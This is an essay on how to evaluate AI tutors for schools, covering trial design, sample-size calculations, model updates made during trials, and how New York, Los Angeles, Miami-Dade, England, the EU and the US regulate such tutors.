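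Independent standardized tests matter because earlier tutors produced much smaller gains on them than on tests that researchers wrote. They add little cost for researchers where a district already gives them, as in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo. However, the test in that trial also determined students' exercises, so it was not fully independent of the product.

Harm reports are hard to interpret without the number of conversations and a comparison group. Ten complaints could come from a thousand conversations or a million. Distress and bullying also occur in schools without the tutor, so staff in the comparison schools should record them in the same way. Someone also has to read a random sample of conversations to find errors that nobody reported.

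### Why every assigned student counts

Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the tutor with everyone not assigned to it, whether or not they used it. EEF's *Evaluation glossary* explains that researchers keep dropouts in the results because students who leave a study probably differ from those who stay.

Suppose 1,000 students get a tutor that teaches them nothing. The 200 most conscientious use it every week and average 60 on the final test, as they would have without it. The other 800 average 47.5. The average for all 1,000 is 50, the same as for students in the comparison schools. A vendor that compares only its regular users with the comparison schools can report a gain of 10 points, or 0.5 SD if the standard deviation is 20. An intention-to-treat analysis, which includes all 1,000 students however much they used the tutor, correctly finds a gain of zero.

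Matching regular users with students who had similar earlier scores reduces this problem but does not remove it, because two students with the same score may differ in how hard they are willing to work. This limits what schools can learn from the studies that Accelerate commissioned for 2025–26, which cover about 21,000 students in fourteen states and compare students who used a tool with similar students who did not. Accelerate has promised to publish every result, which at least prevents vendors from reporting only the best ones.

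Excluding students from the analysis can also make a good tutor look bad. Among all students in the Tennessee analysis, those with Khanmigo started 0.04 SD behind the others, a gap that chance could explain. Among students still attending the remedial sessions, those with Khanmigo started 0.09 SD behind, which *One Click Away* attributes to stronger students leaving the sessions.

Intention-to-treat analysis also counts harm to students who never open the tutor. If their class gives up a lesson a week for it, they lose that lesson too and may learn less. The analysis also keeps schools that drop out, which is common, in the groups they were assigned to. Of the 20 schools originally in the Tennessee trial, one broke the random assignment by moving students between grades, one lacked the staff to run its remedial sessions, and one left after the first year because it was closing.

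Schools reasonably want to know how a tutor affects the students who use it. Researchers can estimate this with the complier average causal effect, which *Estimation and Identification of the Complier Average Causal Effect Parameter* defines as the average impact on those who comply with their assignment. In the simplest case, they divide the effect on all assigned students by the share who used the tutor because of the trial, much like the calculation behind the 0.14 SD figure for Khanmigo. This assumes that the tutor had no effect on other students, so it fails if non-users lost a lesson. A district deciding whether to buy should still expect the smaller effect across all assigned students, unless it has a plan for getting more of them to use the tutor.

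### What to compare the tutor with

New trials should compare the AI tutor with usual teaching, the same practice software with the AI switched off, and an existing ITS. Usual teaching is the essential comparison because it tests the first condition of safety.

Some comparison students, who receive usual teaching, will use a general chatbot at home. In a 2025 RAND survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, 54% of American middle and high school students said they had used AI for school. Researchers should not try to prevent chatbot use, because it is what would happen without the tutor, but they need to survey both groups about it. Usual teaching may also include other practice software, as it did in most of the Tennessee schools.

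If each group had its own set of about 80 schools, comparing the tutor with three alternatives would require 320 schools. It would be cheaper to randomly assign schools to the software or to usual teaching, then switch the AI on for a random half of the students in each software school. With 80 software schools and 60 students in each, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.05 SD between students with and without the AI. The comparison between AI and usual teaching would lose almost no precision. Students without the AI might use a friend's screen, which would make the tutor's effect look smaller than it is. Assigning whole classes would reduce this sharing but require more schools.

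The comparison with an existing ITS fits better in a separate trial, in districts that already own one. Researchers could randomly assign schools there to keep their ITS or replace it with the new tutor.

### How many schools

Sixty students from one school give researchers less information than sixty students from sixty schools, because students who share teachers and a neighbourhood tend to have similar scores. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools, so a value of 0.15 means 15% of the variation is between schools. Analysts have to allow for it even when they count every student. The Youth Endowment Fund, another British charity, requires both this and intention-to-treat analysis in its guidance (YEF (2026)).

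Bloom, Zhu and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical Issues in the Design of Group-Randomized Studies*, give a formula for the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect. If half of the schools get the tutor, and researchers ignore the extra clustering of students within classrooms, it can be rearranged as:

Schools needed = 4 × (2.8 ÷ effect)² × [ICC × (1 − A) + (1 − ICC) × (1 − B) ÷ n]

ICC is the intraclass correlation, n is the number of students tested in each school, and A and B are the shares of school-level and student-level variance that a pretest explains. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, and the 4 comes from treating half of the schools.

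Suppose a trial has an intraclass correlation of 0.15, 60 students per school, and a pretest that explains 70% of the variance between schools and 50% between students in the same school.

1. The school part is 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045.
2. The student part is 0.85 × 0.50 ÷ 60 = 0.007.
3. Together they make 0.052.
4. To detect 0.10 SD, multiply by 4 × 28², or 3,136. The trial needs about 163 schools.
5. To detect 0.20 SD, multiply by 4 × 14², or 784. The trial needs about 41 schools.

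| Assumptions | Schools to detect 0.10 SD | Schools to detect 0.20 SD |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 163 | 41 |
| 120 students per school | 152 | 38 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.10 | 118 | 29 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.20 | 209 | 52 |
| Pretest explains only half of the school-level variance | 257 | 64 |
| No pretest | 515 | 129 |

Testing twice as many students in each school reduces the number of schools needed by only 11, while adding a pretest reduces it by about 350. The assumptions behind these figures are realistic but may not hold. Bloom and colleagues cite intraclass correlations of 0.10 to 0.20 as common for standardized tests within a district. Hedges and Hedberg, in *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education*, found that in national samples a mathematics pretest typically explains 70% to 90% of the variance between schools. In low-achieving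 schools it often explains less, though those schools also differ less from one another.

Assigning grades instead of whole schools can reduce the number of schools a trial needs. The plan by Oreopoulos and Low had 56 clusters in 20 Tennessee schools, with an intraclass correlation of 0.095 and a pretest that explained 58% of the variance. With these values, the formula gives a detectable effect of 0.16 SD, the same as in their plan. However, a teacher who works with two grades may carry ideas from one to the other.

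Most education programmes have effects too small for large randomised trials to detect. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 trials with 1.2 million students, commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) and an American government body. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations (SD) and the median was 0.03. With an effect of 0.06 SD, a randomly chosen student from the programme has a 51.7% chance of outscoring one from the comparison group, according to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*. Half of the trials could not reliably detect effects below 0.17 SD, and 40% left it unclear whether the programme worked. EEF replied that this count uses only each trial's headline result on attainment.

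Reviews of the wider literature find somewhat larger effects. The Center for Global Development found a median of 0.10 SD in randomized trials from poorer countries, the same as in an earlier review by the economist Matthew Kraft. But *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) reports that 36% of effects on standardized tests were below 0.05 SD, and Kraft suspects that many more failures were never published. A trial with 40 schools can therefore reliably detect an effect only if the tutor is unusually good. To detect an effect of 0.06 SD, the trial in the example would need about 450 schools.

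A trial with 160 schools is more useful for judging safety than for detecting a typical gain. Its margin of error is about ±0.07 SD, so if it finds no difference, it rules out a loss larger than that. With 40 schools, the margin is ±0.14 SD, and a substantial loss could go undetected. Even with 160 schools, a harmless tutor can fail. If a school system requires the trial to rule out a loss of 0.07 SD, a tutor that makes no difference will pass only half the time, while one with a true gain of 0.03 SD will pass about four times in five.

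### When the model changes before the trial ends

The best argument against a year-long trial is that schools won't be able to buy the version it tested. Barnard and colleagues note that a tool may look different by the time researchers publish their findings. During the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed how the tutor opened, and it redesigned the tutor after the trial ended. The underlying language model may change more often than the interface.

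Researchers who test health apps faced the same problem earlier. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) describes their three unattractive choices: freeze the app and let it become outdated, change it without telling anyone, or change it openly and face the question of what they are testing.

Freezing the tutor's version during a trial gives the clearest result and has few drawbacks in an experiment of a few weeks. Over a year, however, students keep encountering faults that the developer knows how to fix. A tutor company that rents its model from another firm may also be unable to keep the old version, although it could keep a model whose files it can download.

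Developers could instead allow updates and test each one. They would rerun the scripted tests, then randomly give some students the old version and others the new one for a few weeks. With 13,000 students, such an experiment could detect a difference of about 0.03 SD. But five updates in a row that each made the tutor 0.02 SD less effective could all pass, and together they would cancel a gain of 0.10 SD. Some students should therefore always have the practice software without AI, as a fixed point of comparison.

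In a rolling trial, a new group of schools joins each term, and researchers randomly assign each school to start immediately or wait. Each group tests the current version of the tutor. If 40 schools join in each of four terms, the combined result is about as precise as a single trial with 160 schools, but it measures the average effect of four versions after one term of use. To measure the effect of a full year's use, the waiting schools would have to wait longer.

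Mohr and colleagues propose testing a principle instead of a product. Before the trial, researchers write down what the software must do and what the developer may change. For a tutor, the principle might be that students attempt a problem first, then get a hint based on mistakes teachers have listed, then a full explanation. The developer could then replace the language model or move a button, but could not make the tutor give answers on request.

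A principle has to be specific to be useful, because "give hints before answers" describes both the tutor that avoided harm in Turkey and the feedback that worked less well than immediate answers in Cao and colleagues' experiment. Even a well-defined principle gives little evidence of whether a particular product makes mathematical errors or responds well to a child in distress, so each product still needs its own tests for harm.

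The most practical approach is to run a year-long trial of a written principle for how the tutor should behave, keep a dated record of every update, and test each major update in a short experiment before it reaches all students. A change to the principle itself, such as having the tutor start conversations instead of waiting for questions, calls for a new trial. Updating the model during a long trial also undermines the results less than it might seem, because much of what the trial measures depends on people. Even if a better model explains equations more clearly, teachers still have to find time for the tutor and students have to read its explanations.

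### The cost of waiting

Testing delays help for students who could have been using a good tutor. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15, so for many students the realistic alternative to an AI tutor is no tutor.

For students with ordinary lessons, the likely loss from a year's delay is small. If the tutor would have raised scores by 0.06 SD, the average student stays at the 50th percentile instead of rising to about the 52nd. The delay prevents a drop of the same size if the tutor would have lowered scores by that amount. Delay matters more where classes are very large or teachers are absent, since an AI tutor may be the only help available. Waiting also does little to protect students who already use a general chatbot for homework. For them, a school tutor that withholds answers might be an improvement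 even before anyone has measured its effect over a year.

Much of the delay is avoidable. Half of the schools in a trial get the tutor immediately, and the others can have it as soon as the trial ends. Few school systems can train all their teachers at once, so some schools will have to wait anyway, and a system can run a trial by choosing the order at random. According to Accelerate, Miami-Dade's schools gave Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. If the district had started with a randomly chosen half of its high schools, it could have compared the two halves' results a year later.

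Cost is a weaker reason to skip the trial. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis put the cost of an EEF trial at around £500,000, and one with 160 schools would probably cost more. But at $15 per student, a school system with 100,000 students would spend $1.5 million a year on the tutor, even if it didn't work.

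## Who approves AI tutors for schools, and on what evidence

American school districts mostly decide for themselves whether students may use an AI tutor, and the checks they describe focus more on privacy and unsuitable content than on learning. In September 2026 the two largest districts, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' use of generative AI, which includes chatbots and language model tutors. Miami-Dade, the third largest, had already given its high schools Google's Gemini. European governments set more of the rules centrally, but they seldom require proof that students learn more with these tools.

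### Restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

New York's one-year moratorium covers all software that lets students use generative AI, from preschool to grade 8. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The moratorium has exceptions for students with disabilities and those still learning English. Up to 50,000 high school students can join one of five pilots under a trained teacher's supervision. The pilots include Quill, for reading and writing, at 15 minutes a week, and Edia, which coaches students through mathematics step by step, at 20 minutes a week.

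The city's main stated reason is that children need teachers and classmates, and need to struggle with hard problems themselves. Mayor Zohran Mamdani also said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo is a possible exception, but it could not separate the effect of the AI from that of the practice exercises. The mayor's claim is therefore roughly fair for the AI itself, though too strong for products that contain it.

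New York City's approval process does not yet test whether tools help students learn. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the process covers data privacy and security, and the city intends to add instructional effectiveness. The city is also developing "a limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. A coalition of parents, educators, students and experts will recommend future policy in April 2027, before the school year ends.

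Any gains from the pilots will be hard to detect. Twenty minutes a week comes to 12 hours over a 36-week school year. If those hours were as productive as practice in the Tennessee trial, students would gain about 0.09 SD. Under the sample-size assumptions used earlier, a trial that assigned whole schools would need around 200 schools to reliably detect a gain of that size.

The Los Angeles school district now uses software to block generative AI on its laptops and tablets for students of every age, an estimated 378,000 in total, Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions will apply while the district reviews instructional use and safeguards. A committee will send recommendations to the school board. Some board members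 learned of the block only when staff announced it.

The block does not cover students' own devices unless they sign in with a district account. Students can still paste word problems into a chatbot at home, as the ALEKS records suggest many do. The district has mainly stopped the use that teachers could supervise. It also imposed the block at every school at once, so it has no comparison group to show whether students learned more as a result.

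### Access in Miami-Dade

Miami-Dade's school district blocked chatbots in 2023. Its technology staff later spent months comparing nearly a dozen tools for accuracy, privacy and fairness, according to WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025). Staff also posed as teenage hackers and tried to provoke racist, violent or sexual replies. The district chose Gemini partly because Google offered content filters for teenagers and agreed not to train its models on what students typed. It then began introducing the chatbot to more than 105,000 high school students.

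When asked for an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* in a demonstration for principals, Gemini offered to help structure one. Districts should run scripted tests like this, but with repeated requests, because students who want an essay will ask more than once. Google's Iris Valle promoted the product as working like a personal tutor (Valle (2025), in *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education*), but none of the checks WLRN describes measured learning.

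Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which board members brought to a meeting that March, proposed that the superintendent explain how the district selects AI tools and compile the data it uses to measure their effect on learning. In July 2025, Local 10's *Superintendents announce upgrades for 2025-26 school year in South Florida* (2025) reported that a district-wide audit would evaluate the new tools' effectiveness.

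The district's stated reasons for expanding access are more about the future than test scores. Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Developing Districtwide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2025) describes AI as a transformative force in learning, work and everyday life. It also proposed the first district-wide guidance on which assignments students may use AI for, months after the rollout began. In February 2026 the district added free SAT practice through Gemini, and Superintendent Jose Dotres said the aim was to help every student succeed "regardless of their zip code" (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2026).

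### England's safety standards

England's rules give the most detail on how a tutor should behave. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, is guidance mainly for suppliers. Under these standards, products should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, resist attempts to get around the filter, and avoid flattery. They should also look for signs of distress, including spikes in night-time use, and alert the staff member responsible for child protection.

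The standards also address over-reliance. By default, a tutor should ask for an attempt, start with hints, and show a full solution only after the student has genuinely tried. It should also report how often students ask it to do their thinking. The plain chatbot that lowered exam scores in Turkey would not meet these standards.

The default also rules out complete worked examples, and the exception the department gives is for reviewing prior knowledge. The research suggests nearly the opposite exception. Worked examples tend to help beginners most, and the Turkish students were reviewing topics they had already been taught when ready-made answers harmed them.

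Suppliers do not have to run a trial before selling a tutor, but they must support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". Many may struggle to provide it. A government-funded pilot found that most of companies' claims about their educational technology are "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*).

### A national programme with trials attached

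England is also paying companies to develop AI tutors. In April 2026, the UK government offered £300,000 each to up to eight organizations (*Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). The tutors are for pupils aged about 13 to 15, in English, mathematics, science and languages, and could reach 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. They must meet the safety standards, and the suppliers will report on the tutors' impact at the end of the pilot.

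Developers' own reports would be weak evidence, since their evaluations of earlier tutors found much larger gains than independent evaluations did. *AI Classroom Tutors*, the government's page on the programme, promises rigorous trials in schools, including measurements of how much disadvantaged pupils learn. Before those trials, the underlying AI models must pass new national benchmarks for teaching quality and safety. The programme has selected its developers but is still designing the tools with schools, so it has no results on learning yet.

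The government wants to make successful tools available nationally from 2027. But a trial starting in September 2027 and lasting a full school year would not finish until summer 2028, so a national launch in 2027 would have to rely on shorter studies.

Three separate randomized trials in spring and summer 2027 will test chatbots that schools can already use. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* gives their designs:

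| Subject and age | Comparison | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics homework, 13 to 14 | Gemini's Guided Learning or usual homework support, for six weeks | In class | Up to 51 |
| Science revision, 14 to 15 | Guided AI, standard AI or no AI | Unassisted, one to two weeks later | Up to 63 |
| Biology, 13 to 14 | With or without AI | About three weeks later | Up to 20 |

The science trial should be especially useful because it can separate the effect of guidance from the effect of having a chatbot. If the mathematics trial assigns whole schools, the smallest effect it could reliably detect with 51 schools is about 0.18 SD under the earlier assumptions, so it might miss a typical gain or a loss of the same size.

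### The European Union's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to perform accurately, allow human oversight and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In education, these include software that evaluates learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process" (quoted in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*). The requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

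Many tutors may not be subject to the duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret the high-risk category narrowly. Under the draft, an intelligent tutoring system that only gives feedback is not high-risk, and neither is software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises. A tutor is high-risk if its reports help a teacher decide final grades.

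A mastery rule is harder to classify. It evaluates what a student has learned and uses the result to steer what comes next, which seems to match the Act's wording. The European Commission's draft exempts such steering when it is part of everyday practice, but elsewhere treats software that chooses the level of course or training module as high-risk. A tutor that decides when a student may start the next module could fit either description.

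Even for high-risk tutors, the Act does not require evidence that students learn more.

### American evidence tiers

The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on American schools, does address evidence of learning, which it sorts into four tiers. Strong evidence requires a well-run randomized trial. Moderate evidence requires a comparison of similar groups without random assignment, and promising evidence requires a correlation that adjusts for differences between students. The lowest tier requires only a research-based reason to expect a benefit and an effort to study the results. The State of Connecticut's *2025 US Department of Education Publication Archive* lists a federal guide to applying each tier to educational technology.

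Some federal grants, chiefly those for improving low-performing schools, can pay only for programmes in the top three evidence tiers. A district that spends its own money or accepts a free chatbot needs no study. A programme can qualify for a tier with one favourable study, and that study need not test students without assistance. The tiers also do not cover harmful replies or privacy, though other laws protect student data.

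In an August 2026 letter, the US Department of Education urged schools to judge technology by measurable results for students. The letter is not binding, as Ellerson Ng (2026) notes in *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools*.

| Rule or process | Proof of learning | Content safety | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| English safety standards | Evidence for claims, but no trial | Yes | Yes |
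| English tutoring programme | Trials planned | Yes | Yes |
| EU high-risk category | No | Risk management, if the tutor is high-risk | Mainly under separate law |
| US evidence tiers | Yes, for some federal grants | No | Under separate law |
| New York's approval process | Not yet | Not yet | Yes |
| Miami-Dade's selection of Gemini | None described | Yes | Yes |

### Accelerate's evaluations

Accelerate's studies from the 2025–26 school year were meant to give districts the evidence on learning that these rules rarely require. Accelerate, a nonprofit, paired companies with independent researchers, and the companies and districts agreed to take part before they knew the results. It designed the studies to meet the second federal tier, moderate evidence.

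One of the first findings is that regular Goblins users in Deer Valley had a 0.11 SD advantage. Barshay concluded that the study cannot prove that the tool caused the gain. Such a study can still count as moderate evidence, which is a weakness of the tier system.

Accelerate also chose products that schools were already using. A district adopting a product for the first time may see a smaller benefit, as first-year results for Cognitive Tutor and Khanmigo suggest. The studies could still be useful to New York, because Accelerate has been evaluating Quill, which is in one of the city's pilots.

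### Restriction, rapid access or conditions

Supporters of restriction, including New York's mayor and the Los Angeles group Schools Beyond Screens, argue that companies should prove a benefit before children use their products. Some Chicago school board candidates want a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). The results from Turkey and Maryland support caution about chatbots that students use alone, but they are weaker evidence against supervised practice with hints, which New York's moratorium also covers. A moratorium produces no evidence unless someone runs trials while it lasts.

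Miami-Dade's leaders and Google favour rapid access, and the federal government has encouraged schools to adopt AI since 2025. Miami-Dade's leaders argue that students will need AI at work and that many already use it without guidance. These are reasonable grounds for teaching students about AI, but schools can do that without an AI tutor. New York, for example, plans two 45-minute lessons on AI for every high school student. The fairness argument is stronger, since wealthier families can buy human tutoring, but students may not benefit equally from the same access. In Sierra Leone, students who were already better at mathematics gained more from Gemini.

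England's government has chosen a conditional rollout. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Implementation is Essential Education Infrastructure* argues for something similar in the United States, with contracts tied to results and checks that schools are ready before they receive money. Tutors in England want to be consulted before the rollout because they fear the tools will lack human oversight (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*).

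The research best supports a conditional rollout, because the effects of language model tutors range from clear losses to useful gains depending on their design and supervision. The conditions have to be strict. Any payment tied to results should depend on the scores of every student assigned to the tutor, not only regular users, on a test the company did not write.

### What the rules leave out

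The English standards cover several of the scripted tests described earlier, including demands for answers and signs of distress. They do not set a maximum rate of wrong explanations, require a tutor to recognize an unusual but correct step, or require a platform to discount answers that a student got from the chat when it estimates mastery. They call for alerts within an agreed time, but a school could still agree to leave them unread until morning.

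The larger gap in these rules concerns learning. None requires an independent trial comparing a tutor with ordinary teaching before a whole school system adopts it, and none sets a limit on how much learning loss is acceptable. The American tiers come closest, but a company can meet them with a study of one version and then sell another. England expects suppliers to test new versions for safety, but not to check again whether students learn.

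New York could fill part of this gap if it extends its pilots. Schools already apply to take part, with up to five classes each, so the city could randomly choose which of a school's classes start first. It could then give all of the classes a test without AI help before the rest start.
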